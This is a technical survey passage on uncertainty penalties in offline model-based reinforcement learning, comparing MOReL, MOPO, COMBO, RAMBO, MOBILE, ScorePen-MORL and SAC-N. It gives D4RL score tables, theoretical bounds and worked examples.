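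MOReL reached a return of 3,642 on Hopper when trained on data from a partly trained policy, whose own return was about 1,000, and 2,354 when trained on data from a random policy. The difference was larger on the four-legged Ant, where the returns were 3,663 and 1,001. MOReL had the highest average return on 12 of 20 datasets, five for each of four robots, but Kidambi and colleagues copied the competing methods' scores from an earlier paper instead of rerunning those methods.

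### Hard stop against soft penalty

*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes MOReL and MOPO as working the same way, except that MOReL truncates rollouts and MOPO subtracts a bonus. Yu and colleagues argue for subtraction because it lets a policy take a few risky steps and then return to familiar ground, whereas truncation would already have ended the rollout.

Suppose five uncertain steps separate the policy from a region that gives a reward of 1 per step forever, worth about 100 at $\gamma=0.99$. If each uncertain step carries a penalty of 2, the soft penalty totals about 10 and the policy crosses, whereas a hard stop prevents it from crossing. The soft penalty gains nearly 90 if the region is real, but if the region is a model error, the policy crosses for an imaginary reward and will fail in the real environment. A theoretically valid $\lambda u$ would prevent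 this, because it would have to be at least as large as the false gain. A tuned $\lambda$ of 1 or 5 gives no such guarantee. A hard stop works however large the imagined reward is, as long as the detector catches the steps leading to it.

The threshold leaves disagreement just below it unpenalised, even when it recurs at every step, and penalises all disagreement above it equally. The reward after stopping matters too. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also cuts off rollouts in unreliable regions, but gives a reward of 0 from there on instead of a large negative one. The policy still learns to avoid these regions if all other rewards are positive, because 0 is then the worst possible outcome. If rewards can be negative, however, ending the episode at 0 may give a higher return than continuing.

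The D4RL results seem to favour the hard stop by a wide margin. In this table of normalised scores, the first three columns come from Yu and colleagues and the last from Kidambi and colleagues.

| Dataset | Robot | Cloning | MBPO | MOPO | MOReL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | HalfCheetah | 2.1 | 30.7 | 35.4 | 25.6 |
| random | Hopper | 1.6 | 4.5 | 11.7 | 53.6 |
| random | Walker2d | 9.8 | 8.6 | 13.6 | 37.3 |
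| medium | HalfCheetah | 36.1 | 28.3 | 42.3 | 42.1 |
| medium | Hopper | 29.0 | 4.9 | 28.0 | 95.4 |
| medium | Walker2d | 6.6 | 12.7 | 17.8 | 77.8 |
| medium-replay | HalfCheetah | 38.4 | 47.3 | 53.1 | 40.2 |
| medium-replay | Hopper | 11.8 | 49.8 | 67.5 | 93.6 |
| medium-replay | Walker2d | 11.3 | 22.2 | 39.0 | 49.8 |
| medium-expert | HalfCheetah | 35.8 | 9.7 | 63.3 | 53.3 |
| medium-expert | Hopper | 111.9 | 56.0 | 23.7 | 108.7 |
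| medium-expert | Walker2d | 6.4 | 7.6 | 44.6 | 95.6 |
| Average | | 25.1 | 23.5 | 36.7 | 64.4 |

MOPO beats MBPO, which has no penalty, on 11 of the 12 datasets. This is better evidence for the penalty than the ablation, which covers two of those datasets. The exception is Hopper medium-expert, where MOPO scores 23.7, MBPO 56.0 and simple imitation 111.9. MOPO also trails the better model-free methods on the medium datasets. Yu and colleagues suspect that data from a single policy has too little variety in its actions for the model to generalise. Many of the averages are over runs with very different scores, such as 63.3 ± 38.0 for HalfCheetah medium-expert.

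MOReL's average is 28 points higher than MOPO's, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of the hard stop. According to Lu and colleagues, MOReL's scores come from the v2 datasets, which contain better data than the v0 datasets used for MOPO. MOReL's lead comes entirely from Hopper and Walker2d, and MOPO scores higher on all four HalfCheetah datasets. The methods also differ in almost everything else. MOReL is given the reward function, trains with a different algorithm and plans over hundreds of steps, while MOPO's rollouts on D4RL stop after at most five. Lu and colleagues raised the average of a MOPO-style soft penalty to 65.2 on the v0 data by tuning its settings, with $\lambda$ ranging from 0.21 to 39.

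Both groups used the real environment to choose settings. Yu and colleagues selected theirs by final performance, and Kidambi and colleagues used test rollouts. Neither group trained on these rollouts, and earlier papers followed similar protocols. But someone with only a dataset could not have chosen settings this way and would have had to guess $\lambda$ or the threshold.

### The general theory of pessimism

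Late in the same year, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, set out what any penalty of this kind has to achieve, whatever the method behind it. They consider tasks of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1. Write $\mathbb{B}_h V$ for the correct Bellman target at step $h$, that is, the expected reward plus the expected value $V$ of the next state, and $\hat{\mathbb{B}}_h V$ for its estimate from the data. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, works backwards from the last step and computes

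$$\hat Q_h(s,a) = (\hat{\mathbb{B}}_h\hat V_{h+1})(s,a) - \Gamma_h(s,a),$$

limited to the range of possible returns. It then picks the action with the highest $\hat Q_h$ in each state. Penalising the reward by $\lambda u$ in a learned model does the same with $\Gamma = \lambda u$. MOReL's rule corresponds roughly to a $\Gamma$ that is zero for known pairs and enormous for unknown ones. The backup still serves as a textbook example of pessimism in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, which also mentions a version that subtracts the penalty from Q-values without any transition model.

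The penalty $\Gamma$ is a valid $\xi$-uncertainty quantifier if, with probability at least $1-\xi$ over the datasets one might have collected,

$$\big|(\hat{\mathbb{B}}_h\hat V_{h+1})(s,a)-(\mathbb{B}_h\hat V_{h+1})(s,a)\big| \le \Gamma_h(s,a) \quad\text{for all } s,\ a \text{ and } h.$$

This is a weaker demand than MOPO's in one respect. MOPO's $u$ has to bound the error for a whole class of possible value functions, while $\Gamma$ only has to cover the error for the value function that the algorithm itself has computed. The words "for all" remain. When the condition holds, the learned policy falls short of the optimal policy $\pi^*$ by at most

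$$2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

The expectation is taken under the optimal policy in the real environment, so poor coverage of bad actions does not matter as long as the data covers the good ones. Jin and colleagues therefore do not need to assume that the dataset covers everything.

The proof splits any policy's shortfall into three parts. The first is intrinsic uncertainty, the estimation error along the optimal policy's path. The second, which Jin and colleagues call spurious correlation, is the selection effect from the hundred-action example, where the policy tends to choose actions whose errors happen to raise their estimates. The third, optimisation error, disappears if the policy always takes the action with the highest estimate. A valid penalty eliminates spurious correlation because no estimate can then exceed its correct target.

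No algorithm can remove intrinsic uncertainty. Kidambi and colleagues prove this with a chain of states in which the only reward is at the far end and, for most states, the log does not show which of three actions leads forward. Any policy learned from that log has to guess in those states, so it needs exponentially many steps to reach the reward. Their lower bound for this case matches MOReL's guarantee up to a logarithmic factor. Jin and colleagues show a similar limit for linear MDPs, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features, and their algorithm matches it up to factors of the feature dimension and the horizon.

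A valid penalty can also be constructed for linear MDPs. When each state-action pair has its own feature, the penalty is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n+1}$, where $n$ is the number of times the pair occurs in the data. Such penalties can be far too cautious. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) reviews a sharper version for small problems with countable states, in which the penalty is roughly $\sqrt{\text{variance}/n}$, where the variance measures how much the reward and next value vary.

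Aleatoric noise therefore belongs in a penalty, because a noisy quantity takes more data to estimate, but its contribution has to shrink as data accumulates. If the outcome on the wet stretch has a standard deviation of 2 and the log contains 10,000 examples of it, the statistical uncertainty in the mean outcome is about 0.02. MOPO's predicted noise would still be 2, however many examples the log contained.

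What if $\Gamma$ fails to cover the error? Let $\Delta_h(s,a)$ be the amount by which the actual error exceeds the penalty, and 0 where the penalty is large enough. Putting this into the decomposition of Jin and colleagues gives a shortfall of at most

$$2\sum_h\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\Gamma_h] + \sum_h\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\Delta_h] + \sum_h\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\Delta_h].$$

The middle term may well be small, because the optimal policy does not depend on the dataset and has no particular tendency to visit state-action pairs where errors occur. The last term is measured along the learned policy, which training has selected for high estimates. Suppose the penalty is too small by 0.1 at one state-action pair in a thousand, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps. A policy that met these pairs only by chance would add 0.1 to the bound. If the errors raise the estimates and the learned policy can stay among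 the affected pairs, it adds 100, a tenth of the highest possible return. An uncertainty estimate can therefore be right almost everywhere and still fail as a penalty. Neither MOPO's predicted noise nor MOReL's disagreement is proven to cover the error, so experiments must determine whether they do so at the state-action pairs that policies reach.

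## 2021 onwards: how well the penalties track the model errors that policies exploit

The D4RL robots exist only in a simulator, so researchers can place a robot in any state, apply any action and see where it ends up. In 2021, Lu and colleagues used this to compare uncertainty penalties with actual model errors, including errors that policies had exploited. The better penalties ranked errors fairly well overall, but for one of the two robots they ranked the exploited errors clearly worse.

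Other researchers changed the penalty. COMBO lowers value estimates wherever simulated experience differs from the data, RAMBO trains the dynamics model adversarially against the policy, and MOBILE measures disagreement about values instead of states.

### Six ways to turn an ensemble into a penalty

Lu and colleagues compared six penalties, all of which use the same ensemble of Gaussian models.

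- Max aleatoric is MOPO's penalty, the largest noise that any member predicts.
- Max pairwise difference is MOReL's discrepancy, the largest distance between two members' mean predictions.
- Ensemble variance is the variance of the whole mixture, which adds the predicted noise to the spread of the means.
- Ensemble standard deviation is the square root of that variance.
- Log-likelihood variance comes from LOMPO, a method for learning from images. One member generates a next state $s'$, and the penalty is $\text{Var}_i[\log \hat P_i(s' \mid s,a)]$, the variance of the log-densities that the members assign to it.
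- Leave-one-out KL comes from online reinforcement learning. It merges all members but one into a single Gaussian and computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, between that Gaussian and the member left out.

The log-likelihood variance depends heavily on the predicted noise. For example, the five models predict stopping points of 7, 9, 10, 11 and 13 metres on a stretch of track that the log never covers. If each predicts noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres and the generated stopping point is 10 metres, the log-likelihood variance is 42,000. Doubling the predicted noise to 0.2 metres cuts the variance to 2,625, a sixteenth, although the models' predicted stopping points are unchanged and the pairwise difference is still 6 metres.

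### Unfamiliar data and exploited errors

The first test, called transfer, measures how well a penalty detects errors on unseen data. Lu and colleagues trained models on each dataset and tested them on the other datasets for the same robot, which different policies had collected. They measured error as the squared distance between the predicted and true next state.

The second test uses the errors that an optimised policy finds. Lu and colleagues trained policies in the model without a penalty, using four random seeds and 500 iterations. They compared the return that the model predicted with the return in the real environment, and kept the five policies with the largest overestimates. These policies then generated rollouts in the model. At every step, the researchers loaded the imagined state and action into the simulator and recorded the true next state. (Some imagined states may be physically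 impossible, but the simulator accepted nearly all of them, and the researchers clipped extreme values at ±10.)

The table gives the rank correlation between each penalty and the true error, averaged over datasets. A correlation of 1 means the penalty and the error rank all transitions in the same order, and 0 means the two rankings are unrelated.

| Penalty | HalfCheetah, transfer | HalfCheetah, exploited | Hopper, transfer | Hopper, exploited |
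|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max aleatoric | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Max pairwise difference | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Ensemble variance | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Log-likelihood variance | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Leave-one-out KL | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

As a rough guide, for normally distributed quantities, a penalty with a rank correlation of 0.82 orders about 81% of random pairs of transitions correctly. A correlation of 0.61 gives about 72%, and guessing gives 50%.

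MOPO's predicted noise tracks model error almost as well as ensemble disagreement does. This fits MOPO's ablation, in which swapping one for the other made no difference on the D4RL datasets. The two penalties that depend most on the exact shape of each model's Gaussian track error poorly, although the log-likelihood variance reaches 0.50 on exploited Hopper rollouts.

On HalfCheetah, the correlation with model error falls by about 0.2 between the first test and the second for each of the four better penalties, while on Hopper it barely changes. Lu and colleagues call the HalfCheetah result relatively poor and conclude that the field needs penalties that detect the errors arising in actual offline training. Exploitation may not explain the whole drop, because a correlation also depends on how widely the errors in a sample vary, and the two tests use different samples.

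The second test is also easier than real use in one respect, because its policies trained without a penalty and so were not steered towards transitions where the penalty is too small. Training on a penalised reward does steer policies towards them, because it favours transitions with a high predicted reward and a low penalty. The correlations on exploited rollouts may therefore still overstate how well the penalties track model errors in real use.

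A penalty can have a perfect rank correlation with model error and still be too small for MOPO's theorem, because dividing a penalty by a thousand leaves its rank correlation unchanged.

### Large errors come in spikes

Lu and colleagues found that the median model error across 30,000 rollouts generally rose with the number of simulated steps. Within a single rollout, though, the error typically jumped and then fell as the rollout returned to accurate predictions or familiar states. This recovery supports using a soft penalty rather than cutting the rollout off.

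To test whether the penalties detect the spikes, the researchers labelled the transitions with the largest errors and treated each penalty as a detector. When they labelled the worst 1%, the ensemble standard deviation was larger for a random spike than for a random ordinary transition 93% of the time. Because spikes are rare, however, the average precision was only 0.25. This means that, averaged across thresholds, about a quarter of the flagged transitions were among the worst 1%, compared with about 1% for random flagging.

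A second version of the test used a different label, the distance from a simulated state-action pair to its nearest neighbour in the dataset. For the most extreme 10% of transitions, the ensemble standard deviation ranked pairs correctly 90% of the time when the label was model error and 79% when it was distance. For the most extreme 1%, the figures were 93% and 90%. The penalty therefore follows model error more closely than distance from the data, but the gap shrinks from 11 percentage points to 3 for the most extreme transitions.

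In one Hopper rollout, the model's prediction is wrong at a point where the state and action closely resemble the training data, but accurate at another point far from the data. A penalty based on distance from the data would be too small at the first point and too large at the second.

Lu and colleagues suggest that accurate predictions outside the data may explain why model-based methods work. A small penalty there lets the policy use those predictions, which is the advantage the MOPO paper claimed over constraints. But Lu and colleagues also link small penalties to feature collapse, in which a network maps very different inputs to similar internal representations. The ensemble's members may then agree closely about an unfamiliar state, as they would about a familiar one, while sharing a large error. Low disagreement alone is therefore not enough to tell whether predictions far from the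 data are useful to the policy or dangerously wrong.

### The number of models and the shape of the penalty

MBPO trained seven models and used the best five, and much of the later work kept those numbers. Lu and colleagues found no justification for them, but also no single choice that worked better across settings. Adding models to the ensemble sometimes improved the penalty's correlation with model error and sometimes reduced it, depending on the robot, the dataset and the type of penalty.

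The number of models also changes the size of some penalties. Adding a model can raise a penalty that takes a maximum over the ensemble but never lower it, so a $\lambda$ tuned for seven models may be too large for twelve. The ensemble variance and standard deviation change much less, which makes them easier to tune.

Two penalties can rank transitions almost identically and still train different policies, so correlation with model error is not enough to determine which penalty will train the best policy. In the Hopper experiments, policies reached high performance with the ensemble standard deviation as the penalty, but never with the ensemble variance. On HalfCheetah, the variance brought significant gains. The size of the penalty matters here. When the standard deviation doubles, the variance quadruples, so a variance penalty falls more heavily on a few extreme transitions. In Hopper rollouts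 where the policy exploited model errors, the kurtosis, which measures how much rare extreme values dominate, was 25.4 for the variance and 9.1 for the standard deviation.

### Longer rollouts, larger penalties and the value of tuning

Lu and colleagues expected rollouts longer than MOPO's maximum of five steps to help if the penalty was large enough to discourage the policy from exploiting the model's errors. They reasoned that longer rollouts produce more data under the current policy.

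The first experiment used one setting for all twelve locomotion datasets: ten models, rollouts of 20 steps and the ensemble standard deviation as the penalty. An automatic rule adjusted $\lambda$ during training to keep the average penalty near a fixed target of 1. The average normalised score was 49.0, a gain of 43% over the 34.2 for MOPO when rerun in the same study, and 34% over the 36.7 reported in MOPO's paper. MOPO had the advantage of separate settings for each dataset, so the result is good evidence for longer rollouts and a better-scaled penalty, though the comparison does not separate the effects of these two changes.

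Adding one alternative setting, with 10-step rollouts and a target of 0.5, and keeping the better result on each dataset raised the average to 57.8. Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next settings, then searched over the horizon, the number of models, the penalty type and $\lambda$. This raised the average to 65.2, with statistically significant gains over MOPO on nine of the twelve datasets. Hopper medium-expert rose from 24.9 to 105.8.

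The search chose the ensemble standard deviation on six datasets, the ensemble variance on three and MOPO's penalty on three. It chose horizons longer than 5 steps on ten of the twelve datasets, including six with horizons of at least 37 steps. On the two most heavily penalised datasets, both from Hopper, $\lambda$ was above 37.

Much of this improvement depends on online evaluation. The first setting, which needed no separate choice for each dataset, accounts for 14.8 of the 31 points gained over MOPO, and choosing settings dataset by dataset added the other 16.2. Keeping the better of two settings adds 8.8 points but requires knowing which is better. Lu and colleagues end by hoping for ways to assess agents without querying the environment, which implies that their own selection relied on such queries.

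Their diagnostic tests have a similar limit. Anyone with data from two different policies can run the transfer test offline, but the test on exploited errors, which exposed the weakness on HalfCheetah, requires a simulator.

Tuning also helped on the Adroit hand, but less. For the pen task, the score on human demonstrations rose from 6.2 to 19.0. CQL (conservative Q-learning), a model-free method that lowers the critic's values for actions missing from the data, scored 37.5. Lu and colleagues suspect that their models failed to capture the sparse rewards. (The six Adroit settings in their appendix are identical to six of their locomotion settings, which looks like a copying error.)

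They also found differences between papers and code that make comparisons between methods harder to interpret. For example, the HALT state, central to MOReL's theory, does not appear in its published code. They leave open whether this hard stop helped or hindered MOReL when it outperformed MOPO.

### Lowering values without estimating uncertainty

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *COMBO*, argued that offline learning does not need an uncertainty estimate. Their method keeps MOPO's simulated rollouts but replaces its reward penalty with an extension of CQL. It trains the critic by minimising

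$$\beta\big(\mathbb E_{\rho}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}[Q(s,a)]\big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{d_f}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big].$$

The first term, weighted by $\beta$, lowers the critic's values on state-action pairs from the policy's simulated rollouts, which have distribution $\rho$, and raises them on pairs from the dataset. The last term is the usual error against the Bellman target $y$, computed on a mixture $d_f$ of transitions, a fraction $f$ of them recorded and the rest simulated.

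If the critic could store a separate value for every pair, each update would give

$$Q(s,a)=y(s,a)-\beta\,\frac{\rho(s,a)-d(s,a)}{d_f(s,a)},$$

where $d$ is the distribution of the data. Suppose that half the training transitions are simulated and that they also come from $\rho$. A pair that occurs only in simulation then loses $2\beta$, a pair that occurs only in the data gains $2\beta$, and a pair that is equally common in both stays at its target.

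In the cart example, COMBO lowers the value of going fast at B because the simulated policy does it and the recorded driver never did. It does this whether or not the five models agree that the fast cart docks safely, so it can correct an error that all members share, which a disagreement penalty cannot. But it lowers the value just as much if the models are right, and a wrong prediction close to the data gets little or no penalty. A neural network also shares parameters between state-action pairs, so its corrections will be less precise than the formula suggests.

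The theory guarantees that, for a large enough $\beta$, the critic's average estimate at the start of an episode does not exceed the true value. This is weaker than a bound at every state, but the paper presents it as an advantage over CQL, which in theory underestimates the value of every state in the dataset. As with MOPO's $\lambda$, the $\beta$ that the theory requires may be very large.

The main evidence against uncertainty estimates comes from the two tasks that MOPO's researchers designed to require generalisation. Yu, Kumar and colleagues fitted a straight line between MOPO's penalty and the true model error, and found that the penalty did not predict the error accurately. They extend the criticism to MOReL, which uses ensemble disagreement, but they did not run this test on that measure.

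COMBO did better on those tasks. On halfcheetah-jump, its average return was 5,309, compared with 4,017 for MOPO and 3,229 for MOReL. On ant-angle, it was 2,777, compared with 2,531 for MOPO and 2,660 for MOReL. In a new task, a robot arm had to close a door using data in which opening it was rewarded. COMBO succeeded 98.3% of the time, MOPO 65.8% and MOReL 42.9%. On D4RL, COMBO beat the other offline methods on nine of twelve datasets, though plain imitation scored slightly higher on one of those nine.

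These results show that COMBO works, but not that poor uncertainty estimates caused MOPO's lower scores. Lu and colleagues point out that implementation details or the penalised-reward approach itself could also explain the difference. Their tuned penalty averaged 65.2, slightly above the 64.1 they list for COMBO.

COMBO has a better claim to being an offline method, however, because it does not use online rollouts for tuning. It chooses the setting with the lowest value of $\mathbb E_\rho[Q]-\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}[Q]$, since a low value indicates that the critic does not overvalue simulated pairs. A larger $\beta$ directly lowers this quantity, so the rule probably favours cautious settings, but it requires only a dataset.

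### Training the model against the policy

*RAMBO-RL* (2022) introduced RAMBO, which also avoids an explicit uncertainty estimate. RAMBO changes the learned dynamics to lower the policy's value, while still training the model to predict recorded transitions accurately. The policy then learns to perform well under these less favourable dynamics.

In the cart example, the log records what happens after a slow approach, so an adversarial model that predicts the slow cart will tip over would fit the data badly. The log contains no fast approaches, so the model can predict that the fast cart tips over, and the policy learns to go slow. The pessimism comes from letting the model predict bad outcomes where the data don't rule them out, which doesn't require estimating the error at each state.

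Adversarial training also helps when independently trained models make the same optimistic mistake, since it can change a prediction on which they all agree. It is difficult to decide how much freedom to give the adversary. One that is too weak leaves the optimistic error in place, while one that is too strong can make accurate predictions outside the data needlessly pessimistic, or even distort predictions inside it.

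### Disagreement about values

MOBILE keeps the ensemble penalty but measures a different kind of disagreement. *Model-Bellman Inconsistency for Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that an ideal penalty would measure the error in the Bellman target, and that MOPO's measure of uncertainty about the next state bounds that error only loosely.

Each dynamics model $\hat T_i$ produces its own target, and the penalty is their standard deviation:

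$$y_i(s,a)=r+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'\sim\hat T_i(s,a)}\big[Q(s',a')\big],\qquad u(s,a)=\operatorname{Std}_i\big(y_i(s,a)\big).$$

MOBILE subtracts a multiple of $u$ from the Bellman target used to train the critic.

In the earlier example, the five models predicted that the cart would stop at 7, 9, 10, 11 and 13 metres. If the cart has the same value at all five positions, the targets agree and the penalty is zero, although the positions differ by up to 6 metres. If the track instead ends at 12 metres, with a value of 1 before the edge and 0 beyond it, four of the positions have a value of 1 and one has a value of 0. With $\gamma=0.9$, the standard deviation of the targets, and so the penalty, is 0.36. The penalty would also be 0.36 if the five predictions lay within a few centimetres of the edge, with four before it and one beyond, although the positions would barely differ.

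MOBILE estimates the Bellman error, which is closer to what the theory requires, since both MOPO's $G^\pi$ and Jin and colleagues' condition concern errors in value. The MOBILE paper reports that its estimate was significantly closer to the true Bellman error than those of the other methods it compared.

MOBILE's penalty depends on the critic as well as the models. If one model predicts a tipped cart and another a docked one, but the critic gives both the same value, the Bellman targets still agree. The penalty also doesn't detect errors that all the models share, and it would be zero if the models were perfect. *VIPO* likewise calls heuristic uncertainty estimates unreliable, but it uses feedback from value estimation to improve the dynamics model during training.

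*Leveraging Score-based Models for Generating Penalization in Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists D4RL scores for all these methods and its own, ScorePen-MORL. This table averages the scores over the three robots.

| Dataset | MOPO | COMBO | RAMBO | MOBILE | ScorePen-MORL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | 25.9 | 21.2 | 21.6 | 29.7 | 30.8 |
| medium | 73.3 | 77.8 | 83.3 | 89.6 | 92.3 |
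| medium-replay | 87.1 | 66.9 | 85.8 | 88.5 | 92.1 |
| medium-expert | 95.1 | 101.5 | 80.1 | 112.0 | 112.7 |
| Average | 70.3 | 66.8 | 67.7 | 80.0 | 82.0 |

MOPO averages 70.3 in a later reproduction in the MOBILE paper, nearly twice the 36.7 in its original paper and higher than the averages of COMBO and RAMBO. COMBO's scores are the same as in its own 2021 paper, so the comparison doesn't show that MOPO is the better method. But MOPO's higher score in the reproduction weakens the case that its uncertainty estimate caused its poor early results.

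MOBILE leads MOPO by about 16 points on the medium datasets and 17 on medium-expert, but by only 1.4 on medium-replay, where the data is more varied. RAMBO's results vary more. It scores 77.9 on HalfCheetah medium, above MOBILE's 74.6, but 0.0 on Walker2d random and 56.7 on Walker2d medium-expert, where MOBILE scores 115.2.

### Cliffs at the edge of the data

Liu and colleagues argue that penalties still fail in what they call cliff regions, where the density of the data changes sharply. A robot's joint limit can create such a region, and so can a decision by the people who collected the data. A policy may need to go close to the edge to get a good return, but the model may have no data to support its predictions just beyond it. Liu and colleagues say ensembles fail there because they are not expressive enough to estimate uncertainty accurately where data is sparse.

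They test this with an agent that moves in a plane by at most 0.05 in each direction per step. The data covers a unit square uniformly and nothing outside it. The agent starts near the centre, and the reward is highest at a goal 0.1 from the upper edge.

Liu and colleagues tried eight penalty coefficients from 0.25 to 2 with MOBILE, Count-MORL (which penalises rarely recorded state-action pairs) and their own method. With small coefficients, all three methods sent the agent outside the data and away from the goal. With larger ones, MOBILE and Count-MORL kept the agent away from both the edge of the data and the goal. Neither of these two methods found the optimal path at any of the eight coefficients. Raising the coefficient increases the penalty on both sides of the edge, so it cannot correct an error in the penalty's relative size on each side.

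The example is less conclusive about model error. The agent's true motion is simple addition both inside and outside the square, so a model might extrapolate it accurately. A penalty that tracks model error would then not be expected to rise sharply at the edge, though one that tracks data density would. Reaching the goal also adds little reward, since the stated formula gives an agent about 0.90 per step for staying at the centre and 1 at the goal.

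ScorePen-MORL uses the score, $\nabla_x \log p_{\mathcal D}(x)$, where $x=(s,a)$ and $p_{\mathcal D}$ is the density of the data. The score points in the direction in which the density rises fastest, and its length shows how steep the rise is. To learn it, Liu and colleagues add random noise $\sigma z$ to recorded pairs and train a network $h$ to minimise

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\Big[\big\|h(x+\sigma z)+z/\sigma\big\|_2^2\Big].$$

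The network learns the direction back towards the data. ScorePen-MORL subtracts $\beta\|h(s,a)\|_2^2$ from the Bellman targets of simulated transitions. The density is flat in the middle of the uniform square, so the penalty should be close to zero there and rise steeply at the edge. In the experiment, the penalty followed the square's boundary closely and the agent found the optimal path.

However, the score can be zero where there is no data, because it measures how steep the density is rather than how low. Halfway between two equal clusters of data, for example, it is zero by symmetry. A policy can choose an action in such a gap without passing through the steep regions around it. The theorem behind the method assumes that a small step along the score leads to a well-covered state-action pair, which excludes this case.

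On D4RL, ScorePen-MORL averaged 82.0 and MOBILE 80.0. ScorePen-MORL had the highest score on seven of the twelve datasets in the paper's table, although Liu and colleagues write eight in the text. On NeoRL, a benchmark with narrower data from more conservative policies, ScorePen-MORL averaged 67.0, MOBILE 60.7 and MOPO 28.5. About 4.4 points of the 6.3-point lead over MOBILE come from a single dataset, Hopper with medium-quality data. Liu and colleagues also added their penalty to MOBILE, which raised MOBILE's D4RL average to 81.2. This is slightly below the score penalty's 82.0 on its own, so combining it with ensemble disagreement brought no measurable improvement on these datasets.

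## 2021: penalising disagreement between critics, and the need for hundreds of networks

MOPO, MOReL and MOBILE all rely on a learned dynamics model. In 2021, An and colleagues penalised disagreement between critics instead, without a dynamics model. Their method, SAC-N, changes only the number of critics in SAC, from two to $N$. SAC, the standard online algorithm, had scored close to zero on most D4RL datasets, but SAC-N beat the best earlier model-free methods on the locomotion tasks. However, some Hopper datasets needed 500 critics. A second method, EDAC (ensemble-diversified actor-critic), trains the critics to disagree about actions close to the recorded ones. It reaches similar scores with about a tenth as many critics on Hopper.

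### The earlier case against critic ensembles

A year earlier, Yu and colleagues had argued for learning a model. One of their reasons was that ensembles estimate uncertainty well in supervised learning but were "known to perform poorly" in value-based reinforcement learning. They cited *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tucker and Nachum, 2019), which compares design choices in methods that keep the policy close to the behaviour policy.

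That paper reports a milder finding. Wu and colleagues trained policies with one, two and four critics on data from four simulated robots. Training with one critic sometimes failed to produce a good policy, while four critics were only marginally better than two, so they used two from then on. They also wrote that larger ensembles generally gave better or more stable results but required more computation.

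Their experiment applied only a small penalty. The Bellman target gave 75% weight to the lowest critic's estimate and 25% to the highest. If the estimates follow a normal distribution, the lowest and highest are equally far from the mean on average, so the target is half that distance below the mean. The penalty is therefore about 0.3 standard deviations for two critics and 0.5 for four, whereas SAC-N with 500 critics subtracts about 3. The policy constraint also prevented most of the actions that an ensemble penalty is meant to discourage.

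Fujimoto and colleagues had tested critic disagreement without such a constraint. They trained ensembles of 4 and 10 critics on a million expert transitions from Hopper, and trained the policy only to minimise the standard deviation across critics. With a perfect uncertainty estimate, the policy would have imitated the expert, because the recorded actions would have been the most certain. The value estimates stayed stable, but the policy's actions differed from the expert's, and it performed worse than their constrained method. They suggested that a much larger ensemble might work but would need a lot of computation.

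The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains why critic ensembles had helped online exploration more than offline learning. An exploring agent only needs an uncertainty estimate that includes good behaviour among the possibilities, because it can rule out the wrong ones by trying them. An offline agent needs the estimate to show how far it can trust each value. If the estimate is too high, the policy learns little, and if it is too low, the policy exploits errors in the values.

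### Taking the minimum of many critics

SAC already trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, a technique called clipped double Q-learning. *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) extended this to $N$ value functions to control estimation bias. Several offline methods also used the minimum of two critics, but combined it with a constraint or another penalty. An and colleagues wanted to know what effect the minimum has by itself.

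In SAC-N, every critic trains towards the same target,

$$y = r + \gamma\Big(\min_{j=1,\dots,N} Q'_j(s',a') - \beta\log\pi(a'\mid s')\Big), \qquad a'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s'),$$

where $Q'_j$ is the slowly updated copy of critic $j$. The actor learns to maximise

$$\mathbb E_{s\sim\mathcal D,\;a\sim\pi}\Big[\min_{j=1,\dots,N} Q_j(s,a) - \beta\log\pi(a\mid s)\Big].$$

The terms with $\beta$ are SAC's usual bonus for keeping the policy random. The minimum in the target limits how much overestimation passes back to earlier states, and the minimum in the actor's objective discourages the policy from choosing overvalued actions. The method needs no estimate of the behaviour policy and, unlike CQL, doesn't have to sample unfamiliar actions to lower their values.

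Suppose three critics value going fast at point B at 3, 1.5 and 0.4, and all three value going slow at 1, which the log supports. The average for going fast is about 1.6, so a policy trained on the average goes fast and tips the cart over. The minimum is 0.4, so a policy trained on the minimum goes slow. With only the first two critics, the minimum would be 1.5 and the cart would still tip over. A single low enough estimate rules out an action, and a larger ensemble is more likely to contain one.

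### Why the minimum acts as a penalty

Suppose the critics' estimates of a state-action pair are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each estimate is then $m+\sigma Z_j$, where $Z_j$ is a standard normal variable, and the expected minimum is

$$\mathbb E\big[\min_j Q_j\big] = m - c_N\,\sigma, \qquad c_N = -\,\mathbb E\big[\min_j Z_j\big].$$

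The coefficient $c_N$ depends only on the number of critics. For two critics it has an exact value, because the smaller of two numbers equals their average minus half their difference:

$$c_2 = \tfrac12\,\mathbb E\,|Z_1-Z_2| = \frac{1}{\sqrt\pi} \approx 0.56.$$

An and colleagues apply the approximation from the hundred-action example to ensembles of any size, which gives coefficients of 0.60 for 2 critics, 1.56 for 10, 2.25 for 50 and 3.03 for 500. Taking the minimum is therefore like using a lower confidence bound whose $\lambda$ depends on the number of critics. For large $N$, the coefficient grows roughly as $\sqrt{2\log N}$, as *UNIQ* (2026) notes, so increasing the penalty this way soon requires very large ensembles, with about 19,000 critics needed for a coefficient of 4.

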